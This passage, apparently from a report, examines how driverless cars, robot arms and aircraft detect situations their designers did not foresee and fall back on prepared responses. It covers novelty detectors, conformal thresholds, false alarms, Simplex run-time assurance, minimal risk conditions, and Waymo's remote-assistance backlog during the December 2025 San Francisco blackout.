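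The repairs may also have been too narrow. Problem sub-classing depends on recognizing a kind of event with little computation, but closed lanes can be marked in ways that look nothing alike. A sign on a ramp, a line of cones and a weaving patrol car all mean that drivers should not go on. An engineer can treat these as separate kinds of event and make a repair for each, or treat them as one kind and build a much more general detector.

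Hazard classes also interact, as the misplaced priority on "other freeway hazards" shows. With 50 classes, there are 1,225 pairs, and the software must respond sensibly to any pair that can occur together. For instance, a new rule that keeps the car out of coned-off lanes must not make it hit a stopped lorry.

Checking a repair on the road also takes time. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, or about one day in every 13, presumably because cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. By the rule used above for miles, Waymo would need about 38 days without an entry to be 95% confident that such days had become rarer, and about 380 days to show a tenfold improvement. These estimates are rough because the spring restrictions reduced the cars' exposure. Simulation is much quicker, but it covers only the layouts that engineers put into it or can generate.

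An advantage of shared software is that one repair reaches every car. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks in June, and human drivers cannot learn from each other's mistakes that fast. Hogan expects the cars to improve "recall by recall". That is plausible for situations that recur often, but it will be slow if there are very many kinds of rare situations. For rare situations, the June measure of slowing down when in doubt seems more promising because one response covers many layouts, but it still depends on the car detecting that something may be wrong.

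### The San Francisco floods

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and water came up through the manhole covers. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists another car disabled at a second location. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause.

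The car on Oak Street stopped for water, as the car in the April recall should have done. Stopping was probably safer for anyone inside, but it worsened the traffic jam, much as stalled Waymo cars had done during the city's blackout in December 2025. A rule that only forbids entering the water is incomplete on a street where one lane is still passable.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited storm forecasts, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. City officials had also asked people to avoid non-essential travel. A pause like this is reliable because no car has to recognise a flood, but it also stops service on the region's dry streets. The approved domain includes all rain, so Waymo sets the practical limits day by day.

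### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Even with these limits, Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to the company's latest figures, which Potter reports. Waymo divides the number of crashes its cars have without a human driver by the miles they drive that way, then compares the result with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmarks draw on crash records and estimates of traffic in the areas where Waymo operates.

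Fairly large errors in the benchmark would not eliminate the differences. If the true human rate of injury crashes were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have 64% fewer. The figure for serious crashes is less certain because such crashes are rare. For example, if a fleet had two serious crashes when 40 were expected at the benchmark rate, the observed reduction would be 95%, but allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

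The comparison also has limits. Waymo noted in January that its human benchmarks were for surface streets, so the comparison it described then is not evidence about freeways. Waymo also performs the analysis itself. Its cars drive no miles while the service is paused for a storm, whereas the human data include people who drove through storms. The comparison counts only crashes, so it leaves out cars that enter a construction zone or block a flooded street without crashing.

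A low average can also hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary driving and 40 in strange situations, which make up one mile in 10,000. A driverless car has 0.7 in ordinary driving and 1,000 in strange situations. Its overall rate is

0.9999 × 0.7 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.8

per million miles, which is 80% below the human rate of about 4. Yet in strange situations it crashes 25 times as often as a human. Even if such situations became ten times as common, it would still have 58% fewer injury crashes overall.

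This supports Waymo's case to some extent, because replacing human drivers with such cars would prevent many injuries. But the remaining risk would fall on different people, such as freeway repair workers, who spend much of the working day in places where the cars do badly and gain less from their good record elsewhere. To measure that risk, regulators would need to know how many closed lanes the cars approached and how many they entered, as well as how many crashes they had.

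## Noticing that a situation is new

CIRCA's planner needs lists of states to build its tests, but nobody can list every camera image a robot is unprepared for. Learned detectors are instead trained on ordinary operation and measure how much the current situation differs from it, so engineers don't need examples of new situations.

### From sensor readings to an alarm

At run time, a detector scores each time window, which may be a single camera frame or a few seconds of data, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Its input can be raw sensor data, the features that the machine's neural network computes from that data, or the difference between what the machine predicted and what it observed.

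Raw images are a poor basis for a novelty score because they change constantly in ways that don't matter, such as when a cloud passes. A network's features leave out some of this variation because the network learns to keep mostly what it needs for its task. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore compute novelty from features, using two additional networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its outputs on data from successful runs. The copy's error is usually small on familiar input and large on unfamiliar input, so it can serve as the score.

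Much recent research uses robot arms that run vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, describe a distance-based detector for these models. Each time the model looks at the scene, it plans a short sequence of movements. The detector uses the features that the model computes just before its final layer:

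1. After training, the software runs the training data through the model once and records the features.
2. It computes their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. During operation, it takes the features f of the current observation and computes their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).
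4. It does this separately for each position in the planned sequence and uses the largest D² as the score.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, it raises an alarm.

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to normal variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance, D², if it occurs in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it occurs in the second.

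The distance can stay low even when a robot behaves erratically in familiar surroundings, so VLA-FAIL also checks whether the robot keeps changing its plan. The robot carries out only part of each planned sequence before it plans again, so successive plans overlap. VLA-FAIL measures how much the plans differ where they overlap, relative to the robot's speed, and averages this over recent steps. It raises an alarm if either the distance or this average is too high.

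This takes very little computation. On a fast graphics card, it increased the time per planning step from 136 to 139 milliseconds for one model and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for another. Preparation took a little over an hour. Several other detectors generate 32 alternative plans at every step, which made them too slow to run in real time.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

The distance has no natural cut-off. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one with a stated false-alarm rate. Engineers collect n ordinary runs that they did not use for training, note the highest score in each run, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, they set the threshold at the score in position

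k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. If the next ordinary run comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any network and any distribution of scores.

However, the guarantee covers only familiar data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that how well the detector flags new events depends on the score. A detector that raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet the same guarantee but flag only 5% of new events.

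The stated rate is also an average over all sets of runs the engineers might have collected, and the true rate for a small set can be much higher. With 20 runs and α = 5%, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest score, and the true false-alarm rate has a 12% chance of exceeding 10%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate that holds with high probability for the set in use, but such stronger guarantees can make the detector miss more outliers.

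Seligmann and colleagues used only 20 runs to set their thresholds, so a single unusual run could raise a threshold a lot. On one block-handling task, the distance score separated failed from successful runs fairly well, but at the chosen threshold it caught only 7% of the failures. Adding the check on changing plans raised this to 52%. Across six real-world tasks and two models, the full detector caught between 33% and 100% of failures. It raised false alarms in up to a third of successful runs, although each of its two thresholds was set to allow 5%. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since there were only about 80 runs per task and model.

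### Measuring errors of prediction

A detector can also have the machine predict what it will observe next and treat a large error as a sign of novelty. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built such a detector for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, which they used to read gauges. It works as follows:

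1. A pretrained network compresses each camera frame into a short numerical code.
2. A world model predicts the code of the next frame from the current one.
3. When the next frame arrives, the software computes its actual code and measures the gap between the two.
4. It takes the largest gap in a clip of about ten seconds and compares it with a conformal threshold.

Ho and colleagues trained one world model on successful gauge readings and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. If only the success model predicts a clip well, the software classifies the clip as a success. If only the failure model does, the clip is a known failure. If neither does, it is an anomaly, possibly caused by glare or blur. This is more useful than an alarm alone because the robot can respond differently to each class. For example, it can return later to a gauge it failed to read, or zoom in on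 a blurred one.

On 135 test clips, with the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the detector correctly classified 91% of successes, 92% of known failures and 91% of anomalies. At the 95th percentile, these figures fell to 76%, 89% and 77%, and at the 100th, the detector recognised no anomalies. A higher threshold makes both models accept more clips, so more anomalies pass as ordinary and more clips fit both models.

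The best figures probably overstate performance slightly, because Ho and colleagues compared seven scores at three thresholds on the same clips. They also say they cannot assume the conformal guarantee holds, because lighting, operators and hardware may change after calibration.

On recorded video, the detector classified the situation about two to three and a half seconds before a human observer could. On the actual robot, one classification took about three minutes, mostly because the robot had to send the images over a network to a remote computer. That delay does little harm when the robot is reading a gauge, but a car at 45 mph would travel more than two miles in that time. The models need only about 1.5 gigabytes of storage, so Ho and colleagues suspect that they could run on board.

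### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if new situations are rare. Suppose it checks one window per second, and one window in 10,000 contains a new situation. It detects 95% of new situations and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary windows. In 10,000 windows, or about 2.8 hours, it produces on average 0.95 true alarms and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is true is

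0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats it as a natural measure of error when a detector tests many data points. Here the false discovery rate is about 99%, although the false-alarm rate is 1%.

If every alarm stops the machine for 30 seconds, the false alarms add 50 minutes to less than three hours of work. If every alarm instead starts a ten-second analysis on the onboard computer, false alarms keep the computer busy about 10% of the time, so there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that it will be analysing one when the real event arrives.

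Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a justified stop prevents more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. That may well be true for a slow robot on a pavement, but it is less clear for a car on a motorway.

To get one false alarm per true one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% with no loss of detection. Setting a conformal threshold at that level requires more than 10,000 ordinary windows. Another option is to require alarms in two consecutive windows. If errors in neighbouring windows were independent, this would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and detection only to 90%. But the glare that causes a false alarm in one window is often still there in the next, so the real gain is smaller.

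Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated what false alarms cost a simulated robot arm that stops and starts again after every alarm. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while stopping a good one wastes it. The highest false-alarm rate at which the detector is still worth using is, in simplified form,

f\* = p / (1 − p) × (average saving per failed run / cost per false alarm)

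where p is the share of runs that fail. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The real monitors they tested looked good by the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of them beat simply letting the robot carry on.

Failures were common in these simulations, with 66 of 481 runs failing in one set. If only one run in 10,000 failed and the losses from each failure and false alarm stayed about the same, the acceptable false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.002%. But a failure in these simulations wastes only time, and many more false alarms would be acceptable in a robot that could injure someone.

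### Novelty and relevance

Many false alarms are triggered by inputs that are new but that the system can handle. A lorry with an unusual mural may be unlike anything in the training data, but a car can follow it like any other lorry. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch a network's wrong outputs rather than by whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's experiments, testing monitors on unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

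Conversely, a dangerous situation can look familiar. Driverless cars often see traffic cones and freeway lanes, so a novelty score could stay low as a car enters a closed lane. VLA-FAIL can also miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, because neither its features nor its plans look unusual.

Römer and colleagues try to filter out harmless novelty by raising an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also uncertain. This reduces false alarms, but it misses failures in which the robot is confidently wrong. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm on either of its two signals alone, so it catches more kinds of failure but risks more false alarms.

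A more direct approach is to describe in words what should not happen. In *OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rules before the robot starts a new task, based on rules for other tasks. Each rule specifies when it applies, what counts as a violation and which exceptions are allowed. For example, the rule about dropping things applies while the robot is carrying an object. It is a violation if the object falls before the robot properly releases it, but the object may rest on a support along the way. A pen on the table is therefore normal before the robot picks it up and a problem if it has just slipped from the gripper.

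While the robot works, a vision model called Jev answers fixed questions about recent images and gives a probability for each answer. OLED combines the answers over time, and it reports a rule violation only if consecutive checks confirm it. Sun and colleagues tested it on tasks for which it had no training examples:

| Dataset | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Balanced accuracy |
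|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro (simulation) | 76% | 10% | 83.0% |
| ViFailBack (real robot) | 75% | 33% | 71.0% |
| SAFE-WidowX (real robot) | 70% | 31% | 69.7% |
| SAFE-Franka (real robot) | 68% | 60% | 54.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. OLED did better than the other trained detectors on all four datasets but hardly better than guessing on SAFE-Franka, so rules about meaning address the problem of relevance but do not yet solve it.

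Jev typically answered in 0.33 seconds, and 95% of its answers took no more than 0.58 seconds. Replacing it with the larger GPT-6.1 Sol raised balanced accuracy on ViFailBack from 71.0% to 75.6%, but also raised the typical response time to 9 seconds.

### Whether alarms come early enough

A detector that computes quickly can still raise its alarm at the wrong time. On ViFailBack, Sun and colleagues counted OLED as right on a failed run only if its alarm fell within 25 frames of the moment when things went wrong. OLED met that standard in only about a third of failed runs, and it was right in 38.75% of all runs, counting successful runs without an alarm. In a further test on two real-world tasks, OLED's alarms on failed runs were off by an average of 10.6 seconds in one task and 15.6 seconds in the other. These averages count early and late alarms alike, and an alarm ten seconds before anything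 goes wrong is probably a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later.

Even a well-timed alarm may not prevent failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulation's state at many points during each run, then restarted from those points with different responses. In 32 of the 66 failed runs, the robot's estimated success rate was below 50% from every point they tested, whether it carried on or first performed a scripted recovery.

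Many tests also exaggerate how well detectors give early warning. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with a clock that uses no sensor data. In many experiments, a successful run ends as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A clock that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than most successful runs will therefore catch nearly all failures.

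On a task called PushT, this clock had a balanced accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 71.2% for the detector of Römer and colleagues. It roughly matched or beat that detector on four of five tasks. To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new runs and changed only the rule for when a run ends, which raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 96.5%.

Elapsed time is a legitimate clue, and a clock needs about as little computation as a detector can. But its alarms come late, and on a measure that gives less credit to late alarms, it was never significantly better than Römer and colleagues' detector. A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment, where the clock is no better than chance. A quarter of the way through the maximum time, Römer and colleagues' detector had a balanced accuracy between 53% and 67% on the four tasks that had enough runs to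 measure it. So on some tasks the detector picks up information beyond elapsed time, though not much.

Li and colleagues also measured how much camera images add for a detector that already knows the time and the robot's position and actions. In 1,248 runs, images raised the probability that a failing run scores higher than a succeeding one by 0.0035, short of the 0.02 target they had set in advance. They conclude that useful early warning of failures has not been established. The test covered only two tasks, so images may well help more on others. It did not include VLA-FAIL or OLED, but both also count an alarm at any point in a run, so their accuracy figures may partly reflect run length.

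### What the sensors cannot register

If a car's sensors give identical readings for rock and lava, any detector computes the same score for both. Its detection rate on lava therefore equals its false-alarm rate on rock, and lowering the threshold raises both rates equally.

A heat sensor would let the car detect lava, but designers are unlikely to fit one unless they have thought of heat as a danger. Without one, a prediction-error detector could still react once the tyres began to melt and the car moved less than its model predicted, but by then the car would already be on the lava.

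## Responses prepared in advance: stopping, retreating and asking for help

An alarm helps only if the machine can then do something safer than carry on. After an unanticipated event, it may have neither the knowledge nor the time to work out a new plan, so engineers give it a fallback response, a simple action prepared in advance for when the normal plan no longer applies.

A fallback can suit an event nobody foresaw because one action is often safe in many situations. For example, halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter, whether the obstacle is a horse, a sofa or a fallen sign. The designers don't have to predict the obstacle if they know how the car brakes, which they can measure. A single fallback can therefore cover many situations that a universal plan would have to list separately.

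A response prepared in advance is rarely the best one for a particular situation, and sometimes it is wrong. For example, a car that slows down because it cannot interpret an approaching tsunami is worse off than one that turns round.

### Rules stated in abstract terms

Marron and colleagues propose writing such responses as rules about abstract concepts, for example "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions connect each rule to a particular machine. One set specifies which sensor data count as "danger" or "not understood". Another specifies what the machine's motors, brakes and steering should do to "slow down" or "get away". The same rule then produces different movements in different machines:

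| Rule | Car on a public road | Delivery vehicle on a factory floor |
|---|---|---|
| When you cannot understand what is happening, slow down | Reduces its speed on a highway | Stops immediately |
| When sensing danger, get away | Makes a U-turn on a city street | Switches into reverse |

To use the first rule, an engineer could define "not understood" as a novelty score above a threshold. If a better detector becomes available, the engineer changes only that definition, not the rule or the braking. Separating the definitions from the rule also saves design effort. With 20 kinds of sensor evidence for danger and four types of vehicle, linking each kind of evidence directly to each vehicle's response would require 80 responses. If the rule is instead written in terms of danger and getting away, and the vehicles have similar sensors, the designer needs only 24 definitions, one for each kind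 of evidence and one for how each type of vehicle gets away.

The rules can conflict. A strange object approaching fast triggers both "slow down" and "get away". Marron and colleagues give no order of priority, but they suggest that designers rank states by how desirable they are, which could settle some conflicts.

Some of their other principles are about getting more information before committing to a response. A factory vehicle whose path is blocked by a large unknown object could search the internet for images of the object and prod it gently to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. The vehicle might need an extra sensor or a robotic arm to do this, so the designers have to add that equipment before they know what the vehicle will probe.

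A machine can also copy others. If a car's own lane is empty while a long queue fills the next one, its lane is probably blocked ahead, and the car should join the queue. This takes very little computation and might have kept some of Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes in 2026. But a car that copies the drivers in front also copies their mistakes, and they may be following each other into a flood.

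Marron and colleagues also want machines to accept unrequested help. A passer-by should be able to warn a car of danger ahead, and a machine stuck without a connection should display enough information for a stranger to contact its owner, even if only on a printed sticker.

Marron and colleagues compiled these principles from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop, and did not test them on a machine. The principles are sensible, but they don't specify exactly when the machine should switch to its fallback. Control engineers have studied that question in much more detail.

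### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of designs in which software checks a controller's commands during operation and replaces the unsafe ones. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, a simple, verified backup controller, and a monitor that chooses between the two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

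In a typical version, the following happens many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate gently".
2. The monitor predicts the machine's state after one control interval under that command.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, the backup controller takes over.

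*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the check as computing what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the backup controller ran from then on. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, and the backup takes over whenever a command fails this check, the machine stays in recoverable states. This holds only if the monitor and the backup controller work correctly.

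This design is attractive for unanticipated events because the monitor doesn't have to identify why the complex controller has gone wrong. It responds the same way to a strange object, a software fault or a bad training set. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can also update the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

The machine also needs a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. If the monitor does this as soon as the machine is back inside the boundary, the complex controller may immediately steer towards the boundary again, and control may switch repeatedly between the two controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum "dwell time", during which the backup controller stays in control so that the machine can settle. Other systems wait for a person to inspect the machine and reset it.

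### Computing the switching boundary

A machine can lose the ability to avoid an accident before it breaks any safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the prepared response at the limit of the states from which the machine can still recover, well before the crash.

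For a car that brakes in a straight line, the boundary is simple. If the car's speed is v, its strongest braking is a, and the wall is at distance d, the car can still stop when

v² ≤ 2 × a × d

A car heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with braking of 6 metres per second squared, needs 33.3 metres to stop. Suppose the complex controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The car would move 2 metres closer to the wall and then need 34 metres to stop from its slightly higher speed. The monitor should therefore refuse the command if the wall is less than 36 metres away.

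Engineers can work out the set of recoverable states in advance and store it as a formula like this one, so the check takes almost no time. But for a machine with many moving parts, finding the set may be intractable, and the methods that do work often produce one that is much too small. The monitor then interrupts the complex controller unnecessarily.

The alternative is to simulate the backup controller during operation. The monitor predicts the machine's path under the backup and checks that it stays clear of obstacles and ends in a state the machine can safely stay in indefinitely, such as standing still. This needs more computation while the machine is moving, but it handles changing surroundings better because the simulation can use the latest positions of obstacles. Long predictions are less reliable than short ones, so many designs combine the two methods. Engineers find a modest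 safe set in advance, and the machine searches for a short path into it.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a related approach for simulated and small-scale vehicles, in which the monitor computes all the states a vehicle could reach within a short time. If that set touches an obstacle or overlaps with the states another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over. The monitor can run out of time to finish this check. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs therefore store a safe sequence of commands and use it whenever verifying a new one takes too long.

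Uber's software in Tempe had no such boundary. A monitor that calculated the last moment to brake could have shown that there was no time for the one-second pause before braking.

The calculation depends on an accurate model. If ice reduces the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the car in the example needs 133 metres to stop instead of 33, and a monitor set for a dry road will switch far too late. Engineers can assume the worst plausible braking, but then the car has to drive very slowly on dry roads as well. The monitor also protects only against dangers that its safety rules cover, so it would let a car drive onto lava if it classed lava as road.

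### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a fallback of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors a human pilot instead of a complex program. It repeatedly predicts the path an F-16 would take if it began a recovery now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path enters that margin, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear of the ground.

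In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds.

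Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is slightly older. Both counts appear to be several years old, so the total is likely higher now. The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure describes what the system should be able to do, and neither organisation reports how many such crashes have happened with it switched on. Still, each save is strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive.

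Much of the design effort went into keeping the system from interfering. Its developers ranked their requirements in order as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Interference could undermine collision prevention because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, to find out when intervention would feel justified. From the results, they decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. It also stays inactive during landings and refuelling, and if a subsystem it depends on has failed.

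Auto GCAS can handle many unanticipated causes, since it works the same way whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or looked at the wrong thing. But its designers did anticipate the danger itself, which is hitting the ground. The ground is large and fixed, and the aircraft carries a map of it, whereas a driverless car has no map of everything it might hit.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

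The corresponding fallback for a driverless car is to reach a minimal risk condition. In January 2020, the British standards body BSI first defined this as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records that the definition changed five months later to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The new definition is easier to check but weaker, because a stopped car may still be in a dangerous place.

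*ISO 23793-1:2024* (iTeh Standards, 2024) is an international standard that covers stopping both in a traffic lane and on the shoulder.

Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022) that the term needs a minimum standard. Smith distinguishes the condition a car can reach with whatever still works from the condition people should expect it to reach. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both, because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the automated system can do. But the car could still physically reach the shoulder, so people should expect it to, and Smith counts the stop in the lane as a failure of the automated system.

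Without this distinction, the requirement would exclude very few systems. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can achieve, any system that can stop achieves it. Even a system that needs a human to take over would qualify as Level 4 if it stopped in its lane when nobody took over.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules consist of two parallel texts with the same technical requirements, one of which is UN Regulation No. 185. Inside its operational design domain, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The regulation renames the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition".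 If a system relies on a human to take over and that person does not respond, it must bring the vehicle to this condition by itself.

The rules are firmer about when a car must do this than about where it should end up. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed guidance is that the regulation prescribes neither the process nor the end state. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE International pointed out in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text did not require companies to report a car that stops in an unsafe location, and did not define such a location. So for now, the UN has not adopted anything like Smith's minimum. Leaving the end state open is reasonable given how much roads vary, but without reports of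 stops in unsafe locations, regulators will find it hard to learn which stops cause harm.

### When stopping is not safe

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe circling as a substitute for stopping in fixed-wing aircraft, and a safe orbit as the equivalent for spacecraft. But an aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out, which is how one of Atkins and Durfee's simulated flights ended. Its fallback eventually has to include a landing, which is much more complicated than braking.

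Garmin's Autoland system carries out a response prepared in advance on some small aircraft. AvioRadar's *Garmin Autoland saves an aircraft for the first time* describes its first use in a real emergency, in December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air 200 transmitted the emergency code about 15 minutes after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to early reports, the pilot had become incapacitated. According to the news reports collected in OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), the system took control and landed the aircraft safely. One landing is little evidence of reliability, but it shows that a prepared response can be a long procedure as well as a single action.

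A car can stop, but if it stops in a live lane, it endangers the traffic behind. Suppose it stops on a motorway in fog, and a driver doing 30 metres per second (67 mph) first sees it from 80 metres away. The driver covers 45 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared over the remaining 35 metres slows the second car only to about 22 metres per second (49 mph) before it hits the first. If the first car had slowed down and moved to the shoulder instead, there might have been no collision.

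On a city street, other drivers usually have time to stop, but the stopped car may block someone who urgently needs to get past. Fortune reports that before California approved Waymo's commercial service in 2023, San Francisco's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic. A car that stops in front of a fire engine is at little risk itself, but it endangers the people in the burning building, and its calculation of its own chance of a crash doesn't include that danger.

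Designers can partly address this by preparing an ordered list of stopping places instead of a single stop. Smith's list runs from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. The car would take the best option it can still reach safely. Reaching a better stopping place requires more working sensors and computation than braking does, so the car still needs the cruder options in case those fail.

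### Remote assistance as a limited resource

Companies often combine stopping with a request for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the person who answers a Waymo car's request sends a signal about the safest action but does not take over the steering. The car then normally continues by itself.

Asking for help lets a car use human knowledge to handle events that its designers did not foresee, but human attention is also limited. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests require 30,000 seconds of work per hour, which occupies about 8 operators.

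The company needs a few more operators than that, because requests arrive unevenly. Under the usual queueing theory assumptions about random arrivals and answer times, the average wait is about 34 seconds with 9 operators and about 1.4 seconds with 12. A few extra operators therefore shorten the wait considerably on an ordinary day, and a company with 20 might feel very safe.

Now suppose something raises the rate of requests tenfold, to 10,000 an hour. The fleet needs about 83 operators. The 20 on duty can answer 2,400 requests an hour, so the backlog initially grows by 7,600 requests an hour.

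The queue cannot keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. It levels off when the cars still driving send requests only as fast as the operators can answer them. At that point, about 240 cars are moving and 760, about three quarters of the fleet, are stopped in the street waiting for an answer, for about 19 minutes each.

A company can add operators, reduce how often cars request help, or take cars off the road. In this example, the 20 operators could support about 240 cars at the higher request rate with little delay if requests were evenly spaced, and somewhat fewer in practice. Removing the other cars early, while they can still drive to a parking place, barely reduces service because they would soon have been stuck anyway.

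### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, and police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city at the time.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

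Cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and other drivers had to swerve around those that stopped in the middle. Fortune reported that one resident counted five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some cars were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed. Waymo paused its service that evening and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Tow truck operators said they were removing cars for hours. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

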